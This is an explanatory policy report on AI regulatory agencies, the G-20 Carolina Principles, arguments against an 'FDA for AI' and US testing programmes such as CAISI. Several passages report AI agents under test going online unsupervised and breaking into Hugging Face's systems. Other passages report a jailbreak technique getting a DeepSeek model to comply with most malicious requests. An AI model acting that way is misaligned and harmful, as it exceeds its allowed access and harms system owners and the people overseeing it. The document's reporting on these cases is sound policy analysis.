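# Why governments have resisted creating AI regulatory agencies, and how existing oversight bodies have performed

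## What an AI regulator could do, and how to judge one

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can give the work to existing agencies, such as those that oversee medicines or banks, or create a new one. Most have used existing agencies, and in 2026 the United States urged the other members of the G-20, a group of large economies, to do the same. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The twenty jurisdictions don't include the United States or China. Close to four in five of the bodies existed before they took on AI work, and the team classed only nine as dedicated AI regulators.

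Nine is a generous count of dedicated AI agencies, meaning public bodies whose main legal task is to regulate AI and that have power to make rules, grant approvals, halt activities or impose fines. Governments designed 31 of the 144 bodies specifically for AI. Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four, a commissioner's office in Kenya, so far exists only in a bill. The other three are the European Union's AI Office and two bodies in the United Arab Emirates.

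Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. "Most capable" is awkward to put in a statute, so legislators have instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

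### Powers, from weakest to strongest

A regulator's tools differ in how far they can compel an unwilling company. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes most of the tools below, with precedents from older industries.

1. Information duties. A law makes developers report what they are building, what tests they ran and what went wrong. US securities law has done this to listed companies since 1934, through annual and quarterly reports.
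2. Testing by agreement. Government experts examine a model because its developer lets them. The developer can refuse, or limit what they see.
3. Rule-making. The regulator turns good practice into binding standards, for example that developers must check whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon.
4. Fines. The regulator investigates a breach, names the offender and imposes a penalty, all after the fact.
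5. Pre-approval, also called licensing. Nobody may release the product until the regulator has cleared it, as with new drugs. A stricter version reaches back into development: in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a certificate before its builders can test it.
6. The power to halt. The regulator suspends or withdraws a model that people already use, or stops a company from training one. This can exist without pre-approval. US securities regulators can bar a person from the board of a listed company, though nobody needs a licence to sit on one.

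Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. By May 2026, some Trump administration officials wanted AI regulated "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, licenses medicines. A few proposals would give nearly every power to one body. Poulos's *A Federal AI Authority*, the platform of a candidate for Congress in Massachusetts, would let a single commission write rules, audit, fine, approve models before release and withdraw them afterwards. Developers would have to prove that their models are safe.

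### Who could hold these powers

The existing-regulator approach leaves AI to the agencies that already oversee sectors such as medicine, finance and transport, under laws already in force. Its advantage is that these agencies already have power over the firms. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued non-binding guidance on AI in 2026, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence, an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues. The weakness is that existing reporting duties may not cover AI failures. A duty written for finance or privacy applies when there is a suspicious transaction or a data breach, so an AI failure that produces neither may not have to be reported, however bad the consequences.

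A testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models and publishes its findings or gives advice, but cannot require or forbid anything, even when a model tests badly. Such institutes can still attract good people. Ball (2025) opposes a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but grants that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff.

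A dedicated national agency would combine technical staff with legal authority. An international body would try to do some of the same work across borders. The case for one is that most countries host no frontier developer, so they have to govern models made abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. But such a body would have only the powers that its member states, including those where the developers are based, agree to give it.

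Several proposals mix these designs by having a regulator delegate part of the checking to the regulated firm or a private auditor. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a watchdog modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that polices US brokerage firms under authority from the securities regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering something similar. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sketched a version in which accredited evaluators test models before and after release while a federal agency supervises.

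### Ideas behind the arguments

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law and the agencies that govern it can adapt. Compute thresholds are an example. In 2025, California's legislators set theirs at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Compute thresholds also take in models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's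 lower threshold by the end of 2028.

Regulators could revise such numbers, but they rarely do. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. Some of those rules may have needed no change, so the figure probably overstates the neglect. Revision is rare partly because of the procedure it requires. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US agency must ordinarily publish a substantive rule in draft, take comments, and send significant rules to the White House budget office for review. Creating the agency could itself take years. Opponents of an agency can cite these delays as a reason to distrust its rules, but supporters can reply that Congress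 seldom passes technology bills, so someone else should have the power to change a number.

Acting earlier has a different problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A technology is easiest to control while it is new, when nobody knows its effects. Once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Something similar happened with Meta's language model LLaMA in February 2023, when the company offered approved researchers the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week users had posted them online in breach of Meta's terms, and nobody could take them back. A decision not to share the weights would have kept them private, but whoever made it would have been guessing what the public would do with them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks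 and Reactions* (2026) recommends provisional rules with scheduled reviews as the default, and separate planning for extreme risks, which may not leave time for a review.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the large technology companies to capture AI regulation in this way. They offer their own internal habits to the government as "best practices", and Dickinson points out that a rival with less money or a different design will then struggle to comply. Capture doesn't require bribery, because officials who know less than the companies tend to defer to them. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues treat expert staff as a protection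 against capture.

Ball worries that groups other than technology firms could capture an AI regulator. He observes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, whereas AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who know how to lobby. A central regulator would give them one place to press for rules such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work.

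A regulator can err through wrongful approval, letting a harmful product through, or through wrongful delay, holding back or slowing a product that would have done more good than harm. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, gives an example of each from Henry Miller, a former FDA official. In 1976 the agency approved a swine flu vaccine that temporarily paralysed a small number of patients. In the early 1980s Miller's team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

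The supervisor was right about the incentives. People injured by a bad drug are identifiable and appear on television, while people who die for lack of a drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, recounts former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt's remark that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, though hearings on approvals were too many to count.

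Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how far this can bend a decision. Suppose a product is harmful with probability p, that approving a harmful product costs the public H, and that withholding a good one costs it B. An official who counts both costs fully approves when

p × H < (1 − p) × B.

If a harmful product would do as much harm as a safe one would do good, a regulator weighing expected harm against expected benefit would approve anything with less than a 50 percent chance of being harmful. An official who expects ten times as much blame for a wrongful approval as for a wrongful refusal gives the harm ten times the weight, and approves only when the chance of harm is below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

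Outside pressure can weaken the tendency to delay. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that links faster drug decisions to media coverage and wealthy patient groups, since both make delay more damaging to the agency. One part of the critics' argument does not apply to all AI models. They regard wrongful approval as the lesser evil partly because it corrects itself: a bad drug brings complaints and lawsuits, and it comes off the market. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of one whose weights anybody can download.

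### The case for a new agency and the case against

Supporters of a new AI regulator usually argue first that it would bring expertise together. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the US communications regulator, told a conference in February 2026 that the government was "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI", and Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) reported calls there for a new body of specialists. Few people can examine a frontier model, and a single agency could form a team of them, whereas a dozen agencies would each have one or two. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) applies the idea to policing, with one independent body that would build up evidence on general-purpose AI and decide when there is enough for police forces to go ahead.

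Another argument for a single AI agency is accountability, since the public would at least know whom to blame. In their proposal *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Dartmouth College students Verma, Salha and colleagues (2026) complain that the United States has sector regulators and inconsistent state laws but no unified way to decide when an AI system is safe to deploy.

Some harms fall outside every sector regulator's remit. Issues in Science and Technology's *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies* describes devices that pass a weak electric current through the skull. Medical regulators oversee such a device when it is sold to treat depression, but a similar one sold to gamers who want to concentrate better gets little oversight. With AI, the gap is often between the user and the developer. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law regulates only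 how AI is used, the police must pursue each fraud, and the company whose model made them possible may not be liable. Schwab and colleagues found a related gap in all twenty jurisdictions they studied, where no legal instrument gives any body the task of combining incident reports from different developers. No body would therefore be responsible for spotting a fault that shows up only across several models.

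Opponents answer that a new agency would write rules before anyone knows enough to write good ones. Dickinson would rely on the general law of injury, contract and crime, which judges adapt case by case, and distrusts early rules because agencies find them hard to revise. This argument is persuasive when a victim can identify who caused the harm and sue, but much less so when the harm is too large for any company to compensate. Thierer, who generally favours informal guidance over regulation, accepts precaution most readily when harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Much of the disagreement is over whether frontier models pose such harms.

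Another objection is that a new agency would duplicate the work of existing ones. US regulators of medical devices and of unfair business practices already have authority over AI in their own fields, and the AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that anyone creating a new agency would have to define the limits of its jurisdiction. Ball also doubts that Congress would fund the agency adequately. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Although both parties have supported the controls, the bureau was still short of money and using outdated computer systems in 2025. He proposes instead that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

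Some supporters of AI regulation also worry about lost innovation. Anderljung and colleagues warn that heavy rules could burden safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. They still want a supervisor that can impose real penalties, but they deliberately leave open whether it should be a new agency or an existing one. Whether to give a regulator strong powers is a separate question from whether to create a new agency, though people on both sides often treat the two as one.

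### Five questions for every case

1. What powers does the body have? The test is whether it can oblige a developer to do something. Britain has twelve binding provisions that touch general-purpose AI, by the count of Schwab and colleagues, and none places a duty on a model's developer. Practice can also exceed the text: Japan has no binding AI law in their sample, but firms there take a ministry's guidance as an order.
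2. What staff and money does it have? A body that cannot examine a model has to take the company's word for it.
3. How fast does it act? This covers the time from a law to the first enforceable rule, and the time that the body takes over a single decision.
4. How independent is it? *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) considers political as well as corporate influence, and gives its top grade to bodies with independence fixed in statute and enforcement powers of their own. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* adds a pressure that is easy to miss, from governments that have already promised the public gains from AI.
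5. What measurable effect has it had? This is the hardest to answer, even for old agencies. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what besides clinical evidence sways the FDA's drug approvals, and ten of them mainly measured how quickly the agency decided, which is far easier to count than whether it decided well. For an AI body the best evidence would be a model that a developer changed, delayed or withdrew because of something the body did.

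## The US campaign at the G-20 against new AI bodies

American officials argued against international AI rules before the United States chaired the G-20. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign an international statement on regulated use of AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, treats the G-20 campaign as the same argument made in a more useful forum. The group cannot compel its members to do anything, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home, and that language is harder to undo than a speech.

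The G-20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and its chair rotates every year. The United States took the chair on 1 December 2025. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists the first theme for the year as prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens" in any industry.

The US demand on AI became specific on 1 September 2026, when ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for a two-day Innovation Ministerial. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, hosted the meeting. A White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters story.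 Bloomberg had described the planned "Carolina Principles" as a commitment by governments to avoid creating new bodies to regulate AI. Kratsios reposted that report on social media, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*.

The campaign came at an awkward time, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had gone onto the internet unsupervised and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI software. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in July by proposing a US body to test the most powerful systems before release, and in a video address he asked the ministers to set up safety tests. Canada's aim also differed from the hosts'. It had announced that its delegation would ask countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety".

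### What the ministers agreed

On 2 September the ministers issued a consensus statement together with the Carolina Principles. "That means we had all 20 countries agree", Lutnick said, in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). His count was inexact, because the consensus presumably left out South Africa, a regular member. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* recounts that the United States had decided to exclude South Africa and had invited Poland to take what Secretary of State Marco Rubio called its rightful place in the group.

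The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* is about four pages long and never mentions artificial intelligence by name. Its three parts cover research, commercialisation and adoption. Most of the discussion of regulation is in part III, whose first six points are relevant to whether a government should create an AI agency.

| Point | What ministers aim to do | Consequence for a new AI agency |
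|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", to use the expertise and enforcement tools that go with them | Favours existing regulators, but each government decides when they are enough |
| 2 | Aim new rules at novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and avoid duplication | New rules are acceptable where there is a gap, whoever writes them |
| 3 | Rely on existing law where possible, and let regulators choose a route for technologies that do not fit it neatly | Regulators get discretion, and the route should then stay stable and predictable |
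| 4 | Prefer standards for results over prescribed methods | Affects how an agency writes rules, not whether it exists |
| 5 | Revise requirements that no longer suit the technology in use | Could justify tighter rules as well as looser ones |
| 6 | Consider the opportunity cost of late or forgone adoption, "among other factors" | An agency should count wrongful delay among its errors |

None of the six points mentions a new agency or forbids one. Points 1 and 2 are the closest to the American position. They state a preference for existing rules, so a government that wants a new body has to show that those rules leave a gap. Supporters of an AI agency would say they can show one, since their case rests on harms that no sector regulator covers.

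Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a regulatory gap, saying they needed new rules because existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone delivery. The example supports new rules but doesn't settle who should write them. An aviation regulator can write rules for drones, but no equivalent regulator exists for general-purpose models. The Principles leave open whether to extend an existing agency's remit or create a new agency.

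The Principles are also non-binding. Each list of points opens with "We aim to", and the ministers ask for flexible application that recognises each member's legal framework and national circumstances. They also call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", which a government could cite to justify creating an AI regulator.

The American negotiators may have drafted the commitment that Bloomberg described and failed to get it adopted, or they may never have put it in writing. Lutnick said only that politics had complicated the negotiations. According to Rozen and Whittington of Reuters, Kratsios was already telling reporters on the first afternoon that China had signed, but he did not give them a copy. Canada's influence is also hard to trace. The Principles include the phrase "public trust" but not the word "safety". The much longer ministerial statement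 of the G20 (2026) uses "safety" once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data on traded products.

Some accounts overstated the strength of the agreement, including the headline of the Japanese news report *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*. Chen (2026), in a Taiwanese commentary on the Principles, lists opposition to dedicated AI regulators as part of their core content. If Stan is right that G-20 language matters because national officials cite it, these overstatements are a practical problem, because a minister who opposes a new agency can now claim the G-20's support and few listeners will check that claim against part III.

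### Why the EU and China could both accept it

The European Union had the most to lose from a ban on new AI bodies, because it had already built one, the AI Office, and its AI Act was in force. The wording that ministers adopted affects neither. Point 2 is consistent with the EU's description of the AI Act as a law for risks that older laws did not cover. The ministers endorse "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" where appropriate in the statement's opening paragraph, and "risk-based" is EU officials' term for the Act's method of placing heavier duties on riskier systems. The ministers also mention respect for fundamental freedoms and applicable legal frameworks.

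The ministers also agreed to wording the Americans could use, stating that outdated or inflexible regulation can unintentionally restrict innovation and that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models suit them best.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, played down the dispute in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she said. She argued that court cases and state laws give Americans many of the same safeguards that Europeans put in one statute. She also said the EU was trying to simplify its rules for business and preparing a framework for testing models before deployment. Virkkunen had an interest in making the transatlantic gap look small, because she had just signed a text that American officials were presenting as a win. Still, US states had been passing AI laws, and lawsuits had forced companies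 to change their products.

The preference for existing regulators matched China's current practice. Chen points out that established authorities such as the Cyberspace Administration of China already govern AI there, so Beijing could sign without changing anything and avoid looking isolated. The sovereignty clause would have suited it as well. It is a guess that China signed because the text required little of it, but events that week support this by showing that Chinese officials were willing to withhold consent when they disliked a text. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that they accepted only part of a separate statement by the G-20's finance ministers because they objected to language about trade imbalances and debt.

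China's signature did not mean it shared the American view of new institutions. In 2025 President Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to develop governance rules, according to TechInformed. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure among the main trends of that summer. The Principles leave room for such a structure because they encourage voluntary international cooperation and permit engagement in international discussions. Nine days after the meeting, a Chinese state-run news site published a commentary by Shen (2026) headlined *The "Carolina Principles" Hide America's Self-Interested Calculations*.

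### Sacks's case against an "FDA for AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and by then an outside adviser, made the fullest American argument at Chapel Hill. He told ministers by video that an "FDA for AI", an agency with pre-approval power, would be "a disaster". IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) gives his reasons.

He first argued that an approval agency would be too slow for AI. A new medicine or aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He predicted that such an agency would become "like a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and that new models would get stuck waiting for approval.

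Sacks also defended what he called permissionless innovation, the freedom to launch a product without first asking the government. He doubted that the young founders of Meta and Google, who started in modest settings, could have gotten their products through an approval process in Washington. He argued that governments could regulate later, once a product had succeeded and people understood its effects.

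His last argument was that AI is already regulated. Existing statutes cover fraud, discrimination, privacy violations, defective products, copyright infringement and non-consensual imagery. In Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026), he called these statutes "a thicket of laws" and opposed any new regulatory body for AI, with or without approval powers.

Sacks said that governments could still consider further transparency requirements, disclosures and audits, and could use antitrust law if AI markets turned into monopolies or duopolies. If developers must disclose their test results, some official has to receive them, notice when any are missing and know enough to spot misleading ones. An existing agency might do this, but it would need much the same specialists as a new one. An agency that only collects reports, conducts audits and issues fines has no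 approval queue, so Sacks's objection to queues applies only to agencies with pre-approval power.

The argument about founders is persuasive when applied to people who build products on other companies' models, but much weaker when applied to frontier models. Sacks himself put investment in AI infrastructure at about $800 billion in 2026, and founders working from a dormitory do not train leading models. A law could exempt small developers by covering only the most capable systems. Defenders of permissionless innovation can answer that agencies tend to expand their remit, and that a start-up planning to grow would have to expect licensing later.

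Waiting until the effects are clear is reasonable when a developer can withdraw the product, but not when anyone can download a model's weights, as Meta's experience with LLaMA showed in 2023. At the same meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked ministers not to restrict such models. Governments that followed both pieces of advice would allow releases that cannot be undone and plan to regulate them afterwards.

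The laws on Sacks's list mostly deal with harm to an identifiable victim, after it has happened. They do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or compare accident reports across companies. The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for both sides because OpenAI was still testing the models. A law on defective products that customers have bought would be hard to apply, and an approval requirement that applied only at release would have come too late. Catching that problem would take rules on how companies run their tests, or inspectors inside the companies.

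Two weeks later, Sacks said that product liability should discipline AI companies, and urged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Constantin observes that Europe had already chosen liability, with strict rules that apply from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. The EU was therefore about to use liability as Sacks recommended, in addition to the AI Act.

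### How long would the queue be?

Simple arithmetic can test the prediction of a queue. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, which is the pace Sacks described. That makes 5 × 6 = 30 models a year. If each review takes 90 days, the average number under review at any moment is

30 × 90/365 ≈ 7.4.

An agency that can run seven or eight reviews side by side would keep up. With staff to finish only 24 a year, it would fall 6 models further behind every year. After two years, 12 models would be waiting. A model submitted then would wait about six months for its review to start and another three for it to finish, and by that time its developer would have four newer models ready. A modest shortage of staff is therefore enough to produce the motor-vehicle office that Sacks had in mind.

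Raising the agency's capacity from 24 reviews a year to 30 would stop the backlog from growing, though a real agency would need some slack because developers don't space their releases evenly. Every model would still reach the public 90 days after it was ready, however many reviewers the agency hired, but new models would continue to come out every two months.

In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A 90-day wait is between a third and a half of that lead, but delaying a model's release would not necessarily delay research. While reviewers examined one model, its developer could train the next and, unless the law also restricted internal use, use the finished one in its own work. Users would certainly go without each improvement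 for three months. The benefit would depend on how many serious faults the reviewers found and got fixed, which the example does not show.

A capability threshold shortens the review queue more than hiring does. If only one model in five is enough of an advance to need review, the agency gets 6 a year and has one or two under review at a time. The agency that could finish 24 a year would then have plenty of spare capacity. But the threshold is hard to set, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will pass the EU's compute threshold suggests how quickly the queue could refill if it is set badly.

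Shorter reviews also help. If each took 30 days, the same 30 models would mean two or three reviews at a time. Under the Trump administration's voluntary framework, officials may get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model. The process was voluntary, he said, "but we of course did it". This makes a short review look feasible, at least when the company cooperates. But it is weak evidence about licensing, because officials in a voluntary process cannot refuse a model. The developer therefore has no refusal to contest, and officials have less reason to fear blame for letting the model through.

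Whether the queue Sacks predicts would form therefore depends on how the agency is funded and how the law is drafted. It could well form, and Ball's doubts about whether Congress would pay for an AI regulator are one reason to expect it. If developers began to release models every month, the number to review would double, so a legislature would have to keep raising the agency's budget, narrow the threshold for review or accept a backlog.

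### The motives reported

Competition with China is one of several explanations observers have offered for the campaign. Chinese companies publish capable models whose weights anyone can download, and these have been gaining on American products. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Reuters that this had made it more urgent for the administration to ensure "the rest of the world stays within the American tech ecosystem". Sacks's warning about the American lead fits this explanation. But competition with China explains opposition to domestic rules better than opposition to foreign ones, since a German or Brazilian licensing agency would presumably review Chinese models too. The United States would have a clearer interest in opposing foreign rules if regulators found them easier to enforce against companies that sell access to a model than against copies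 of a model already in circulation. That is plausible, but the administration did not make this argument at Chapel Hill.

Another explanation is the commercial interest of American companies. Reuters noted that US goals largely matched those of the biggest AI firms, nearly all of them American, which want less regulation or a hand in writing it. Safety requirements could cut their profits by slowing releases or forcing changes to products. The list of speakers supports this explanation, since ministers heard from company heads including those of SpaceX, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Elon Musk told them that new things must be "default legal as opposed to default illegal". But the companies did not all want the same thing. Hassabis asked for safety tests, and by mid-September Sacks was arguing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

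The administration's dislike of foreign and multilateral rules explains more of the record. In its National Security Strategy, it blamed multilateral institutions for "sovereignty-sapping intrusions", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' account of why Trump boycotted the previous G-20 summit. The administration showed the same attitude in Paris, before OpenAI's accident or the quarrel over licensing, and this would explain why American officials objected to new bodies abroad while still considering one at home. During the Chapel Hill meeting, the administration had not decided whether to support an AI regulator modelled on Finra, and its Commerce Department and White House technology office were competing for control of AI policy, according to Axios. A White House spokesperson called the account of a split "fake news".

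The three motives are compatible, and no published document ranks them. The officials involved did not oppose every rule. Fox News reported that Kratsios had earlier told ministers of the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", and that policies to safeguard the public were necessary to earn its trust. The American objection to foreign interference in how a country regulates AI is also hard to reconcile with asking twenty other governments not to set up agencies of their own, and the Chapel Hill texts do not resolve this tension.

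### The Miami summit

The US presidency of the G-20 ends with a leaders' summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. As of 5 December, the leaders had not met and so had not agreed on any text about AI. AI is among the subjects of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' views published beforehand, but the summit may not give it much time. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the United States had cut down the G-20's agenda in July and that sources saw Miami mainly as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

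Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against rules that might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of the technology. Both leaders can hold these positions and still endorse the Carolina Principles, which their governments have accepted. A sentence against new regulatory bodies would be harder to agree on, because the EU has its AI Office to protect and China has proposed an organisation of its own.

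## How the US government oversees AI without a regulator

American officials were already running their own oversight programme when they promoted the Carolina Principles. Congress had not created an AI regulator, so the executive branch used a small testing institute, voluntary agreements, and powers that older laws had granted for other purposes.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that used a Korean War-era law on industrial production to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's task as developing tests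 and guidelines. The institute had no power to demand anything, but the August 2024 announcement said Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of one model from each company.

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, ending the reporting duty. The institute remained, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared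 with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI didn't need permission to test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download their weights, but it still needed an American company's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Mythos and the June order

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public as a cybersecurity threat. Whoever uses such a model first has an advantage, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds and attackers can exploit them. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the administration's new interest in frontier models to that announcement. European officials were also worried. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access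 to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new administration's AI plan. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the agreements cover evaluations before and after release and related research, and called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days.

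Trump then prepared an executive order, abandoned a planned signing in May, and signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may offer covered models to the government for review before release.

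The two versions differ mainly in the length of the review. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. It also states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out to its clients.

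### A framework with private terms

On 4 August, 63 days after Trump signed the order and almost exactly on deadline, officials presented a voluntary framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. The text was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

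Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person at or close to the talks said the framework does not clearly define either phrase. Companies are to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it, with no single agency in charge.

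During the 30-day review, the model is reportedly kept in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees may have only limited access to it. Companies use their unreleased models to write code and help build the next ones, so this restriction could slow research as well as sales and cost them much more than a 30-day delay suggests. At the pace Sacks described at Chapel Hill, 30 days is half the interval between releases. The restriction also has a safety rationale, since the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing.

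Smaller developers had two complaints. Only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, so the leading firms could influence rules that their competitors had not seen. The framework also appears to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, from review. Some developers of these models would rather be included, because customers may come to prefer models they see as government-approved. Nolan notes that, oddly, the exemption also covers the open-weight models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary review could hardly have reached these companies anyway, though CAISI can test their models after release.

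Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret. Developers could train a model to score just under a published threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous cyber tasks might help attackers. Neither reason applies to how long a review lasts, which officials conduct it, or how a company can dispute the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public.

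### The September accord

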